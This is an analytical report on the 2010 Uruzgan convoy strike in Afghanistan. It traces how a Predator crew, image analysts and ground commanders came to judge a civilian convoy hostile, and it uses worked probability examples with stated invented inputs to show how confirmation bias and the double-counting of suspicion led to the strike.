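# Confirmation bias in drone crews' pre-strike observation: the 2010 Uruzgan convoy strike and later cases

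## Who watches a target before a strike, and what confirmation bias is

On 21 February 2010, two US Army helicopters destroyed three vehicles on a mountain road in Uruzgan province, southern Afghanistan. The people inside were civilians, and the strike killed up to 23 of them and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). A Predator drone had followed the vehicles for more than three and a half hours. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army's investigation, concluded that the drone's personnel had ignored or played down information that the convoy was not an attacking force.

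The public record of the Uruzgan strike is unusually full. The Army's file runs to more than 2,000 pages and includes a transcript of the drone crew's conversation. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, describes the documents as the only public record of an armed drone's crew at work during a live operation. Researchers can use them to examine how a crew can watch attentively for hours without correcting a mistake, and what a final check before a strike would need to catch one.

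### From the camera to the commander

The Predator was supporting a US Special Forces team that had landed before dawn with Afghan police and soldiers at the village of Khod to look for a bomb factory. The team's captain, the ground force commander, had authority to order a strike. An airman beside him, the joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), spoke to the aircraft's crew by radio.

The drone's crew worked at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, the first part of geographer Derek Gregory's essay based on the Army's file, describes how they divided the work. The pilot flew the aircraft and did nearly all the talking to the JTAC. The sensor operator, in the next seat, pointed and focused the cameras. A third member, the mission intelligence coordinator, sat outside the control station and exchanged typed messages with other units.

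Another group watched the same video from Hurlburt Field in Florida. A normal mission had two video analysts, a senior analyst called a screener, and a specialist in maps and terrain. The crew called all the image analysts screeners. Cockburn's *Kill Chain* describes one analyst watching the screen while another typed up what it showed. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* recounts that the officer in charge at Hurlburt enlarged the team during the Uruzgan mission. The primary screener, a contractor, told McHale that she had to be "100 per cent OK" with any assessment because the Air Force could complain about her work to her employer. Her caution frustrated the crew.

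The screeners had no direct line to Khod. If one of them saw a child, she or a colleague typed the observation into a military chat system. The mission intelligence coordinator read it and told the pilot, the pilot radioed the JTAC, and the JTAC told the ground force commander, who would decide whether to strike. Any of the three people in between could shorten the message, soften it or leave it out.

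The two men at Khod could not check what they heard. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* explains that the team had chosen not to bring a ROVER, a rugged laptop that receives a drone's video and would also have given them access to the chat. The commander told McHale that analysts with a large colour screen were already watching, and that the equipment was impractical for a team moving on all-terrain vehicles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), the commander could not see the vehicles himself and relied on the crew in Nevada. The crew did not know how heavily he relied on them. Half an hour before the strike, the sensor operator was still guessing that the JTAC had an intermittent picture.

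| Who | Where | Drone's video | Typed chat | Voice contact with Khod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot and sensor operator | Creech, Nevada | Yes, the best available | Yes | Yes, by radio |
| Mission intelligence coordinator | Creech, Nevada | Yes | Yes | Through the pilot |
| Screeners | Hurlburt Field, Florida | Yes, degraded | Yes | No |
| Special operations headquarters | Kandahar, Afghanistan | Yes, degraded | Yes | Yes, radio reports from the commander |
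| JTAC and ground force commander | Khod | No | No | Not applicable |

Cockburn writes that troops on the ground received a picture "full of static and crackling", which seems to conflict with the last row. The likely explanation is that the crew sent a feed to the team's base, about 20 km from Khod, at the JTAC's request. The feed did not reach the men in the village.

Cockburn observes that, in theory, this arrangement had many safeguards: the pilot and sensor operator could check each other, the screeners could check both, and two headquarters in Afghanistan could check everyone. But they all depended on one camera, and some hardly used its video. Lieutenant Colonel Brian Petit, who commanded the Kandahar headquarters, told Gregory that it tended to rely more on the chat, where other people described the video, than on "our scratchy picture".

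### What the video showed and hid

The Predator circled at about 14,000 feet. At night its crew used infrared, which records heat. Warm bodies and engines stand out against cooler ground, but the colours and details people normally use to tell one another apart disappear. Cockburn describes the men and women of the convoy as indistinguishable blobs when they got out of their vehicles. After sunrise the sensor operator could switch to colour but often went back to infrared.

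Analysts grade military video by how much a viewer can make out. At the grade Geographical Imaginations reports for the Predator's camera, a viewer could follow cars and trucks and detect a person standing apart from a group, but could not follow one person within a group or tell a man from a woman. Objects in people's hands were even harder to identify. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* quotes Heather Linebaugh, a former Air Force imagery analyst, on pixelated feeds: "what if it's a shovel, and not a weapon?"

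The system compressed the video to fit the available bandwidth, so other posts received a poorer picture that sometimes froze. Cockburn reports that the video also arrived late, usually by two seconds and sometimes by five, and that the crew's commands took as long to travel back. This delay matters in the last moments before a weapon lands, when somebody may step into view, but hardly at all while a crew is following a truck for hours.

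The narrow field of view probably did the most harm in Uruzgan. A senior pilot at Creech compared it to looking through a soda straw. Zooming out to take in all three vehicles lost detail, so the sensor operator mostly kept the camera on the leading pickup. The primary screener testified that the frame usually held the pickup and part of the second vehicle, and that passengers were invisible unless they got out. The people riding in the open back of the pickup were all male, and the women and children were in the two vehicles behind. Observers could therefore watch the pickup for hours and grow surer of their count of men without learning who was in the rest of the convoy.

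What viewers could recognise also depended on what they knew. The crew spent long stretches debating whether one of the vehicles was a Chevrolet Tahoe, a jeep or a Ford Explorer. Gregory argues that they did so because they could see the vehicles more clearly than they could see the passengers, and because they were more familiar with American cars than with Afghan people.

An officer who watched the recording afterwards at headquarters in Kabul disputed that the picture was so poor, telling the Wall Street Journal that there was "really not a lot of ambiguity" about the women and probable children in it. Geographical Imaginations reasonably questions this, because the officers already knew that women and children were among the casualties, which would have helped them see what watchers had missed during the night.

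### What the rules required

The team operated under American rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force. The rules permitted a strike in self-defence before an attack had begun, provided the target showed hostile intent. According to Holder, hostile intent meant a threat of imminent force against US forces or others under their protection.

Much then depended on the meaning of "imminent". Since 2005 the American definition had specified that it "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", and had allowed people at any level of command to judge imminence from the facts known at the time. An older legal standard, from a dispute over a British attack on an American steamer in 1837, required a danger that left "no moment of deliberation". Most European states also allow self-defence only against an attack that is immediate or already under way. Holder argues that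 the American wording gave the people tracking the convoy more ways to describe it as a threat. If the danger can be hours ahead, a vehicle miles away can count as an imminent threat, and so can many kinds of movement.

Before a strike the team also needed positive identification (PID), defined as reasonable certainty that the proposed target was a legitimate military one. In practice many of those involved used the term to mean that they had seen weapons. Holder quotes the phrase "we have possible weapons but no PID yet", which makes little sense under the official definition. McHale criticised this usage, writing that identifying weapons was "neither required nor sufficient for PID". It changed the crew's task from working out who the people were to looking for rifles, a search that could not easily lead to the conclusion that they were travellers.

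In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, issued a Tactical Directive telling commanders to limit air strikes and similar force against homes and other places where civilians were likely to be hurt. The directive still allowed them to protect troops in combat (Garamone, 2009, *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians*).

### Confirmation bias

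Confirmation bias means seeking, interpreting or weighing evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological research, Nickerson (1998) stresses that it is usually unwitting. Unlike a lawyer, who builds a one-sided case on purpose, a person with confirmation bias builds one while believing they are only following the evidence.

A gardener suspects the neighbour's cat of digging up her flowerbed. She looks out of the window mainly when the cat is about, so she never sees what the foxes do at night. This is selective search. When the cat crosses the lawn, she assumes it is heading for the flowerbed, though it could be going anywhere. This is biased reading. She dismisses holes that appeared while the cat was at the vet as a one-off, but still counts every hole that fits her suspicion. This is unequal weighting. The three can occur separately,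 and they call for different remedies. For example, better instructions about where to look will not help someone who misreads whatever she finds.

Nickerson's review also explains that an observation is useful when it is clearly more likely under one explanation than under the other. The ratio of the two probabilities, known as the likelihood ratio, measures how far the observation should move a person's opinion, and a ratio of one means not at all. For rifles in rural Afghanistan, the ratio was close to one. The officer in charge of the screeners told McHale that there would be weapons "in any large group of men" there. Seeing a few was consistent with either a Taliban unit or wary villagers on a dangerous road. Children in the vehicles would have been disconfirming evidence, an observation more likely if the belief in a Taliban force was false than if it was true.

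Wishful thinking is similar to confirmation bias, and *Embodied Irrationality?* notes that general descriptions do not separate the two firmly. A usable distinction is that wishful thinking skews judgment towards what a person wants, while confirmation bias skews it towards what they already believe, welcome or not. A commander who dreads an ambush, for example, can still find signs of one everywhere. Confirmation bias does not need high stakes, and *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* describes research that looks for it in simple perceptual tasks.

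Starting from a suspicion is not itself a bias. The team at Khod had overheard Taliban radio calls to gather for an attack, and it would have been foolish to forget them when vehicles appeared. Probability theory gives prior information a definite place:

odds after an observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose a watcher begins with odds of three to one that a group is hostile. He then sees a man carrying something long and thin, which fighters and travellers are equally likely to carry. The odds should stay at three to one. But suppose he decides the object is a rifle because he believes the group is hostile, and then counts the rifle as evidence that doubles the odds of hostility. Three such sightings take him to twenty-four to one, although none of them was evidence of hostility. He has used his initial belief both as the starting odds and as new evidence from the camera.

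*Hedonism as a motive for information search* describes accounts in which preferring sources that agree with one's beliefs is rational inference rather than bias. Even if these accounts are right about choosing whom to consult, they do not justify counting the same suspicion as evidence more than once.

### What a last look is for

The last look is the final human observation of a target before someone fires. It is meant to catch mistakes, so it adds safety only if the observer could conclude that the strike should not go ahead.

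In a hypothetical set of 100 convoys that commanders intend to attack, 10 are civilian. If observers taking a last look recognise eight of those ten, and wrongly stop none of the other strikes, the number of mistaken strikes falls from ten to two. About 2 per cent of the convoys cleared for attack are then civilian. If the observers clear every convoy, all ten mistakes remain and the share stays at 10 per cent. The danger is that commanders will feel reassured in both cases.

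Evidence against a strike can be missed or lost at any point between the ground and the decision to attack. The report would have been "no women seen" while the camera was on an open pickup, whether or not women were sitting in the vehicles behind. An observer whose task is to find weapons may miss a child in plain view, and a correct sighting is useless if it never reaches the person who can call off the attack. Nickerson makes the general point that a belief gains more support from surviving a serious attempt to disprove it than from a check that could only have confirmed it.

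The U.S. military issued a revised directive for Afghanistan in August 2010. The version published by U.S. Central Command required the commander approving a strike to determine that no civilians were present. If the commander could not assess the risk, the directive prohibited the strike, with two exceptions concerning danger to NATO and Afghan forces. Under that wording, seeing no civilians was not enough to meet the requirement if the camera could not have shown them.

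## Uruzgan, 04:45 to 05:45: how the convoy was judged hostile

The Special Forces team landed outside Khod at about 03:00 because its helicopters flew only in darkness. Its orders did not allow it to search the village until 06:15, after first light, so the soldiers had to wait more than three hours in a place where they expected an attack.

Geographical Imaginations draws on the Army's file to explain their fear. The base they had flown from was named after a captain who died of wounds from a roadside bomb six months earlier, during another team's mission to Khod. In November a different team had fought the Taliban there for two days. This team had been in 22 firefights in the same part of Uruzgan the year before, and in two more since returning in January. On an earlier mission, an ambush had wounded five of the ground force commander's men as soon as they left their helicopters. The JTAC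 was on the last mission of his tour and told McHale that his anxiety was high.

The soldiers, using night-vision goggles, saw figures on roofs, climbing walls and ducking into irrigation ditches. They also began to hear intercepted Taliban radio traffic (ICOM). In one call that Cockburn quotes, a man urged his listeners to "get all the Mujaheddin together and defend this place". He addressed nobody in particular, and anyone with a radio could hear him. At 04:40 another speaker told fighters to hide their weapons and wait for morning, when the aircraft would be gone.

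Soon afterwards the team's second-in-command saw headlights flash to the north, apparently in answer to lights in the south. At 04:45 the commander reported to Kandahar that the Taliban were moving in two groups to surround his force.

The intercepted calls were evidence that fighters were gathering somewhere nearby, but they seldom revealed where a speaker was. The Predator carried a device that could locate some transmissions, but redactions in the Army's file hide whether it located any that night. Without a location, the team could not tell whether a speaker was in a particular vehicle, in the next valley or in Khod.

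### The clock and the transcript

The times here are Afghan local time, four and a half hours ahead of GMT, following Derek Gregory. Swanson, an anti-war campaigner, instead prints long extracts with GMT times. Cockburn times several early exchanges about an hour too early, giving 4:37 for an argument at 05:37, but his later times agree with Gregory's.

All of these accounts draw on an Air Force transcript that the Los Angeles Times obtained under freedom of information law. Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) published it in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*. According to Holder, in *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations*, the transcript merges a recording of the crew's intercom with one of their radio. Readers therefore get everything the crew said to one another in Nevada, but only what the JTAC said over the radio. Nobody recorded what he and the commander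 said to each other at Khod, which is partly why the crew's crude remarks stand out.

### The first label

At 04:54 the crew of an AC-130 gunship supporting the team reported finding the northern headlights. They belonged to three vehicles heading south, five to six kilometres from the nearest soldiers. The aircraft's commander later described the infrared picture as "trucks full of hot spots".

The JTAC replied at once that "those vehicles are bad", and that they would have to work on "trying to get enough to engage". He mentioned intercepted talk of a Taliban reaction force on its way. Holder points out that nothing tied the vehicles to that talk except their presence in the area. The gunship's commander then told the JTAC that there seemed to be "unlawful personnel" in the back of the vehicles, but did not explain what made them unlawful. The commander later told McHale that the vehicles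 were so far away that he would not have considered them a threat at all without one source, whose name the Army has blacked out. Gregory thinks the blacked-out word is ICOM.

By 05:03 the JTAC was "pretty sure" that the rules of engagement covered a strike. Three minutes later he passed on the commander's request for the gunship to fire in front of the vehicles to stop them. The gunship's commander suggested instead that the Predator, then circling over Khod, should "take a look at these people". Gregory attributes the suggestion to reluctance, since the gunship's sensors could not show who was in the vehicles. Holder sees it as a step towards using more force, noting that the gunship's crew voiced no doubt that the vehicles were hostile.

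The JTAC had first asked for a look at some people. He then asked for the Predator to fly over and see whether its crew could identify any weapons, adding that the team "would really like to take out those trucks". At 05:12, eighteen minutes after the first sighting, he told both crews that the vehicles and everybody associated with them needed to be destroyed. By then the crews had reported vehicles, people, a direction of travel and some flashing lights.

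By then, two of the vehicles had stopped on opposite sides of a river and were flashing their lights at each other. The gunship's commander thought they were signalling, and they probably were. But drivers separated at a river in the dark have good reason to signal whether or not they are hostile.

In the first hour of the transcript, nobody raises the possibility that the passengers were anything other than Taliban. Holder writes that nobody ever does, which goes slightly too far, because at 07:35 the pilot wondered aloud whether they might be locals trying to get away, then decided he didn't think so.

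### Ordinary acts and hostile readings

The Predator's crew found one of the vehicles at 05:09. The pilot reported people in the open and "definite tactical movement", a phrase he repeated several times in the following minutes. The screeners described the same movement as "adult males, standing and sitting".

Tactical manoeuvring, or moving to gain an advantage in a fight, was one of the grounds that could justify a strike before any attack. The JTAC had already used the term at 05:03, when he knew only that the vehicles were heading roughly towards Khod. Gregory says the pilot followed the JTAC's lead, while the pilot told investigators that the gunship's crew had used the term first. On either account, the pilot heard the description before he looked. When asked what the term meant, he contrasted it with the "random manner" in which he would expect normal civilians to move or drive. The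 travellers were normal civilians, and Gregory asks what they could have done differently to look like it from 14,000 feet.

The JTAC was also worried about mortars, which the Taliban had used in the area, and he asked the crew to search for them. The sensor operator then said "possible mortars" over the intercom. On the radio, the pilot was more careful and reported only that people were carrying objects the crew could not identify. A minute later the JTAC called them "cylindrical objects", a detail that a redacted passage may explain. The passengers would have had plenty to carry. They included labourers hoping for work in Iran, shopkeepers going to buy stock and students returning to school, and Cockburn mentions that the women were taking turkeys to relatives in Kabul.

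The crew could think of innocent explanations when they tried. At 05:15 the pilot asked whether something on the ground was a rifle. The sensor operator answered that it might be a warm patch where a man had been sitting. He said he had only recognised rifles when people moved them, slung them over a shoulder or fired them. The pilot said he had been hoping to make out a rifle.

The pilot thought some of the men standing apart from the vehicles looked like lookouts. Gregory thinks they probably were. The party included Hazaras, an ethnic minority the Taliban persecuted, and they were crossing Taliban country at night, so posting a guard was sensible for them, as it would have been for fighters. A sergeant from the team who watched the recording afterwards suggested that the men might have been urinating.

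These small interpretations supported larger ones. At 05:24, after hearing an intercepted call in which a Taliban commander ordered men towards Khod's bazaar, the JTAC told the aircraft that they might be looking at a reaction force with a senior Taliban commander. The Predator's crew had already noticed one person standing away from the rest. The pilot now supposed that this was "one of their important guys", the sensor operator suggested that he had a security detail, and the JTAC got back a report of "a commander overwatching". The call had led the crew to expect a commander, so anyone who treated the call and the sighting as separate evidence would have been counting the call twice.

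At 05:29 the pilot asked whether a man was holding something across his chest. The sensor operator said it was weird that they all had a cold spot there. The pilot said people had lately been wrapping things in their clothes so that nobody could identify the items. A fold of thick cloth hanging away from the body would also look cold on infrared, and men in the Afghan mountains in February would probably be wearing thick clothes.

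The crew had reason to suspect that the men were hiding weapons. An hour earlier a Taliban speaker had told fighters to hide theirs, and the sensor operator recalled a recent case in which a crew had watched men for hours without seeing a rifle, but weapons later turned up in pictures of the bodies. The crew's error was in how they applied this suspicion. On the pilot's reading, a visible rifle would show that the men were fighters, and the lack of one would show that they were fighters hiding their weapons, so the odds that they were hostile could only go up. But if seeing a rifle makes it more likely that a group is hostile, looking properly and seeing none must make it less likely, if only a little. Suppose that a crew watching for half an hour would recognise a rifle in 40 per cent of Taliban groups and 20 per cent of groups of travellers. They would then see no rifle in 60 per cent of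 Taliban groups and 80 per cent of groups of travellers, a likelihood ratio of 0.75. Odds of three to one that a group was Taliban would fall to 2.25 to one. Poor video can weaken this effect almost to nothing, but cannot reverse it.

Just after 05:30 one of the passengers slung something over his shoulder and climbed into the pickup. The pilot and sensor operator both thought it was a rifle. The screeners reviewed the video and called a "possible weapon" on the military-age male (MAM) in the back of the truck. The pilot relayed this to the JTAC as a "possible weapon" and then, in the same transmission, a "possible rifle". Until then the crew had mostly spoken of individuals, passengers and guys. Geographical Imaginations dates their regular use of "MAM" from the screeners' call. The label covered men and older boys seen on video, and McHale later recommended banning it because it had come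 to imply hostility.

### The dispute over children

At 05:36 the screeners typed a message the crew did not want to hear, reporting at least one child near the SUV. At 05:37 they added that the child was helping the men load it.

The sensor operator swore, asked where, and demanded a still picture. He said he did not think "they have kids out at this hour", even if they were shady. The pilot said that assisting the men "means he's guilty". The Air Force's transcript has "listing" instead of "assisting", which Cockburn took to mean that classing the child as a military-aged male made him guilty. Gregory corrects the word to "assisting", which is more convincing because the screeners' message had just used it. If he is right, the pilot was treating a child's help with loading a car as evidence against the child.

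The sensor operator then conceded that it might be a teenager, but said he had seen nobody that short. He admitted that the people were bunched together. When the mission intelligence coordinator said that the screeners were reviewing the video, the pilot asked why they had not said "possible child", and why they were so quick to identify children but not a rifle.

At 05:38 the screeners reported two children at the SUV and none at the pickup, which was not the answer he had wanted from the review. The coordinator read the report out and added that he had not seen two children himself. The pilot radioed the JTAC that the screeners had reported a "possible rifle" in the pickup and "two possible children" in the SUV.

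Accounts differ on whether the screeners used the word "possible". When a senior intelligence sergeant at Bagram read their messages into the record for McHale, none of the reports of children included it, but he maintained afterwards that everything had been "possible" before the strike. The pilot told McHale that when a screener called something and the crew were unsure, they would tell the JTAC that they had a possible. Holder argues that the crew had no authority to change the screeners' calls. From "two possible children", the JTAC could gather only that somebody was unsure. A better report would have said that the screeners saw two children and the crew had not seen them, so that the JTAC could have known that people watching the same video disagreed.

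He acknowledged the message and repeated the commander's plan, which was to let the vehicles come closer, wait for helicopters and then "take out the whole lot of them". He did not ask about the children in the exchange that Gregory reproduces.

At 05:39 the sensor operator was still saying that he doubted the call and hated it. At 05:40 the screeners reported that a man had helped a child into the back of the SUV. The coordinator asked whether this was the child getting in. The sensor operator replied that they were moving and that he would stay with the pickup. He had chosen the pickup as his main subject early in the mission, so he may not have been deliberately avoiding the child. But he followed the pickup even though the screeners had just said the children were in the SUV.

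In the next minute the pilot saw somebody thrown into the back of "that truck" after what looked like wrestling. The sensor operator had also seen two men wrestling. The pilot concluded that the men were probably using human shields, and at 05:41, without consulting the screeners, he told the JTAC that the crew had witnessed the "potential use of human shields". Gregory cannot determine whether this was the event the screeners had described as a man helping a child, or a separate one at the pickup, where men were squeezing into an already crowded open bed. Nobody had seen a person being held or forced to stay in either case.

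The report of human shields could have made a strike less likely, and the crew's squadron commander later argued that mentioning shields would make everyone more cautious. But it also implied that the other passengers were Taliban, because only fighters would need a shield. Ten minutes later the pilot said the reports of children and shields were "both pretty accurate now". He found it easier to believe there were children once their presence fit the belief that the convoy was Taliban.

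The vehicles did carry children, including four younger than six by Cockburn's count. The primary screener, whose sworn account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011), said that she later changed "children" to "adolescents" after judging them to be between 7 and 13. Most people would not call a seven-year-old an adolescent, so the screener in Florida softened the description, as did the crew in Nevada.

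### Two standards of proof

The crew applied a stricter test to reports of children than to reports of a rifle. The crew first mentioned a possible rifle themselves, and when the screeners tentatively identified one, the crew passed this on immediately in slightly stronger words. When the screeners reported children, the crew asked for a still, welcomed a review, said repeatedly that they had seen none, and passed on the result in weaker words. Yet rifles were no easier to identify in the video. The primary screener told McHale that it was impossible to tell from it what the men were carrying.

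There is reason to report possible rifles and possible children early, even when the sighting is doubtful, as long as the report states the uncertainty. A missed rifle could lead to the deaths of American and Afghan soldiers, and a missile could kill a child whose presence went unreported. These risks do not make a blurred shape more likely to be a rifle or less likely to be a child.

The pilot also remembered more weapons than the screeners had identified. He told McHale that the crew saw long cylindrical objects in "probably 200 instances". He then estimated that they had seen about 30 weapons, and finally conceded that the screeners had made only one definite weapons call, or perhaps two. In his report, McHale counted three positive identifications in more than three and a half hours. It is unclear whether these were three weapons or one weapon seen three times, and the primary screener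 thought that no more than two were visible at any one moment.

The screeners made only one of their weapons calls without prompting from the crew. When the crew asks a screener about a rifle, she knows where to look and what to expect, so her agreement is much weaker evidence than if she had noticed the object herself.

Holder says that the passengers turned out to have no weapons and puts the first confirmed weapons call at around 06:30, so no weapons had been confirmed by 05:45. But at 05:36, two minutes after the crew had reported one possible rifle, an officer at the special operations headquarters in Kandahar logged a report from the ground force commander that the drone had positively identified 43 to 55 people in two groups, "carrying weapons". The screeners would later count 21 men and boys and two possible children. Nobody added to the log for the next two hours, so an officer checking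 it during that time would have found a report of about fifty armed people as the latest entry.

### What the evidence supported at 05:45

There was still a reasonable case for suspicion. Taliban fighters were gathering, and vehicles had appeared in the dark from one of the directions the team feared. The Afghan soldiers and police at Khod, some of whom knew the district, said nobody came down from there at night with lights on and that they had seen reinforcements arrive this way before. Even the primary screener, who was more guarded than the crew, told McHale that "they could have been hostile".

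The timing of one movement seemed especially significant. At about 05:26 the JTAC relayed intercepted talk of men getting into vehicles and heading for Khod, just as people on the screen were getting into the pickup and the SUV. The gunship's commander remembered them all stopping what they were doing and piling in. The ground force commander came to believe that every Taliban transmission had an equal reaction on the ground. Such a close match deserves some weight, but less when the radio has been busy for more than two hours and the vehicles keep stopping and starting, because some matches will then occur by chance, and people remember those better than the calls that nothing followed.

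Other facts did not fit the Taliban explanation well. Fighters had just received orders to hide their weapons and wait for the aircraft to leave, so it would have been odd for their reinforcements to drive around flashing their headlights beneath a gunship. The screeners had also sent four messages reporting a child or children, and had stood by the report after reviewing it.

A rough calculation with invented inputs shows how much those reports should have mattered, even to somebody who distrusted them. The odds that the group is hostile again start at three to one. The calculation assumes that 5 per cent of Taliban reinforcement parties have children with them, against half of all groups of travellers. It also assumes that screeners report children in 80 per cent of the cases where they are present and, by mistake, in 10 per cent of the cases where they are not. Screeners would then report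 children in 13.5 per cent of Taliban parties and 45 per cent of groups of travellers, a likelihood ratio of 0.3, which lowers the odds to slightly below even. If the match between the radio talk and the boarding was twice as likely with a Taliban convoy, the odds recover to 1.8 to one, which still leaves more than one chance in three that the people are travellers. An observer who feared an ambush might choose other inputs, but only extreme ones would produce reasonable certainty, the standard for positive identification.

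A careful observer at 05:45 could therefore have leaned towards the Taliban explanation while still treating the question as open. The observer would then have needed to find out who was in the SUV by pointing the camera at it during the next stop.

The rules of engagement had some effect during this hour. At 05:22 the JTAC conceded that the rules "don't fit", because the vehicles were too far away and nobody had identified a weapon. The gunship was running out of fuel, and its commander had been pressing for an order to fire. The ground force commander, who had decided to "let things unfold", still declined to give one, and the gunship left at 05:34. But he and the JTAC were waiting for someone to identify a weapon and for the vehicles to come nearer, and neither had said what would persuade them they were wrong.

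After the report of human shields, he asked Kandahar for helicopters as an "AirTIC", an informal category Special Forces used to bring aircraft close when they expected a fight but were not yet in one. At 05:45 the JTAC told the Predator's crew that more aircraft were coming.

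## Uruzgan, 05:45 to 09:15: the convoy turns away and is struck

The ground force commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, but by the time the request reached the helicopter crews, it had become a report of soldiers under fire.

Geographical Imaginations traces how the request was passed on. The fires officer at the special operations headquarters in Kandahar, who arranged air support, sent it to an Air Force unit in Kabul. That unit could quickly offer only two Kiowa scout helicopters, and referred the request to a different headquarters in Kandahar. The duty officer there authorised the launch in support of a "TIC" (troops in contact), meaning that soldiers were exchanging fire with the enemy. The officer's log does not mention an AirTIC, the informal category the commander had used. At 06:01 the helicopters' base logged a request to cover a TIC, which nobody there had reason to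 question.

The helicopter crews had come to work at 06:00 expecting a routine patrol, and took off at 06:30. The lieutenant leading them radioed that they were responding to a TIC involving two or three trucks "with heavy weapons" and 35 to 50 Taliban. The Predator's crew had not identified any heavy weapons. Gregory found only one earlier report of them, which was made at 03:30, before anyone had seen the vehicles, and concerned fighters coming from the south. One of the helicopter pilots believed the team was "about to get rolled" and wanted to help. A man in the other helicopter recalled learning later that the enemy was only moving towards the team. The helicopter crews could therefore correct their idea of what was happening at Khod, but they had no information of their own about who was in the vehicles.

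### The stop for prayer

The crew had a chance to see who was in the SUV at 06:17, when the convoy stopped after fording a river. One of the women later said that men and women all got out to pray, and that as they left they heard a plane they could not see. The sensor operator had zoomed out "to scan everybody" and said he would hold the picture for about ten seconds, so for once the narrow field of view was not the main obstacle. Nobody reported a woman. The operator was probably looking in the right place, but his camera could not distinguish women from men.

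The crew noticed the men praying. "I mean, seriously, that's what they do," the sensor operator said, meaning the Taliban (Holder attributes the remark to the pilot). The mission intelligence coordinator predicted that the men would do "something nefarious". The primary screener also found the prayer suspicious, and told McHale that she had learned in training that fighters pray before an attack. But devout Muslims ordinarily pray at dawn, so travellers were about as likely as fighters to stop and pray, and the likelihood ratio was close to one.

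During the same stop, the crew and the screeners agreed that they had seen two weapons, and the screeners reported an adolescent near the back of the SUV. The sensor operator answered that "teenagers can fight". When the coordinator pointed out a warm spot in the back of the truck, the sensor operator said it was all their guns.

At 06:27 the JTAC repeated that the commander meant to let the enemy come closer before attacking. The vehicles were then six or seven kilometres from the nearest troops. The plan assumed that the vehicles would keep getting closer to Khod, as a force on its way to attack it should, but their movements could prove this wrong.

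### The turn west

By 06:40 the convoy was heading west. The sensor operator attributed this to "the way the road makes them go" and said they would see whether it turned south again. Holder doubts this explanation because the Army's map, which he says is poorly explained, appears to show the vehicles leaving a road that led directly to Khod and taking another. If he has read the map correctly, the drivers chose to go somewhere other than Khod.

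About ten minutes later two F-15E fighter jets roared overhead. The fires officer had told the commander to expect slower A-10 attack planes, and the commander had asked him to keep them to the south so they would not alert the convoy. The commander was furious and telephoned Kandahar to have the jets sent away, which was done. He believed their noise had made the vehicles change direction. At 06:55 the JTAC told the Predator's crew that after the jets appeared, people on the Taliban's radio had all started talking about stopping movement.

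Gregory accepts the commander's order of events, but the exchange at 06:40 shows that the convoy had turned before the jets appeared. The jets cannot have caused the turn, though they may have affected what the drivers did next. The order matters because a convoy that turns away when jets appear looks like a force that has been discovered, while one already heading west may simply have been following its route.

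At 07:08 the JTAC said the vehicles were either trying to flank the team, by driving around it to attack from another side, or "continuing west to avoid contact". He asked the crew to tell him if the vehicles turned south. The pilot replied that he could not yet tell whether they were flanking or trying to leave the area. Both explanations assumed that the convoy was Taliban.

The sensor operator would not accept even that the convoy was leaving, because he thought it would then have gone back home. When McHale's team asked the JTAC whether the convoy could have done anything to prevent the strike, he similarly answered that it could have "travelled north". Driving south towards Khod had counted as an attack, and driving west now counted as a flanking move. Only going back the way they had come would have helped the passengers, and they did not know that anyone was waiting for them to do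 so.

Because the observers had not considered that the convoy might be travellers, they could not see its turn as evidence of that. The rough calculation for 05:45 ended at odds of 1.8 to one, or about 64 Taliban convoys for every 36 groups of travellers. Suppose 54 of the 64 are on their way to attack Khod and the other 10 have given up. If one in six of the attackers would drive this far past the turnings to the village, and all the other convoys would, 55 remain: 9 attackers, 10 Taliban units that are leaving and 36 groups of travellers. Travellers now make up about two-thirds of the total. An observer who has never considered travellers compares only the 9 with the 10, and concludes that the convoy is about as likely to be flanking as leaving. The inputs are invented, but the JTAC and the pilot held roughly this view at 07:08.

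### "Too far away from blue forces to be flanking"

In Florida the primary screener and a mapping specialist were plotting the vehicles' route on a digital map. At 07:10 the screener and one of her video analysts agreed that the convoy was moving west out of the area. She typed to the Predator's crew that it "looks like they are evading the area". The coordinator replied that the vehicles "may be flanking, too soon to tell right now".

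She was not satisfied, because the convoy had passed every road it could have used to get around the team. She sent a second message saying the vehicles were "too far away from blue forces to be flanking" (blue forces are the Americans and their allies). The coordinator answered that the jets had spooked the convoy earlier. This did not answer her objection, because if the jets had frightened the convoy away, it was leaving, as she had said.

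He seems to have partly accepted this. At 07:19 he suggested over the intercom that the men in the vehicles might have been spooked and "called it off", without mentioning that the screeners thought the convoy was leaving. The pilot asked whether the vehicles were turning south, and the coordinator immediately agreed and pointed to a road. The pilot then radioed the JTAC that the road was trending "back to the south at this time".

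Nobody passed the screeners' assessment to the JTAC. The Air Force's own inquiry later defended the pilot for reporting only position and direction and leaving the commander to judge what they meant. That reasoning has some merit, since the commander knew the ground and could hear the Taliban's radio, but he had no way of knowing that analysts who had tracked the whole route had ruled out the explanation he was considering. One of those analysts told McHale that the crew "were very quick to disregard our assessments" and that their desire to attack got in the way.

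The screeners' dissent was also narrower than it may look in hindsight. "Evading" implies that the passengers were avoiding someone, and the primary screener still thought they could be hostile, disputing only where they were going. That disagreement should have been enough to delay a strike in self-defence, because a Taliban unit driving away from Khod was not about to attack it.

The pilot told McHale that treating the movement as a possible flanking manoeuvre was "the most conservative call". One of the investigators, a former brigade commander, was surprised, because to him a conservative call meant not firing. The pilot meant that he was keeping the soldiers on the ground safe and would not hastily conclude that the danger had passed.

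Each man's usage suits a different decision. Assuming the worst is cautious when deciding whether to keep following the convoy or warn the team, because a false alarm does little harm, but it is reckless when deciding whether to kill everybody in three vehicles. The pilot could have passed on the screeners' view without giving up his own, and the Predator could have kept following the convoy in case the screeners were wrong.

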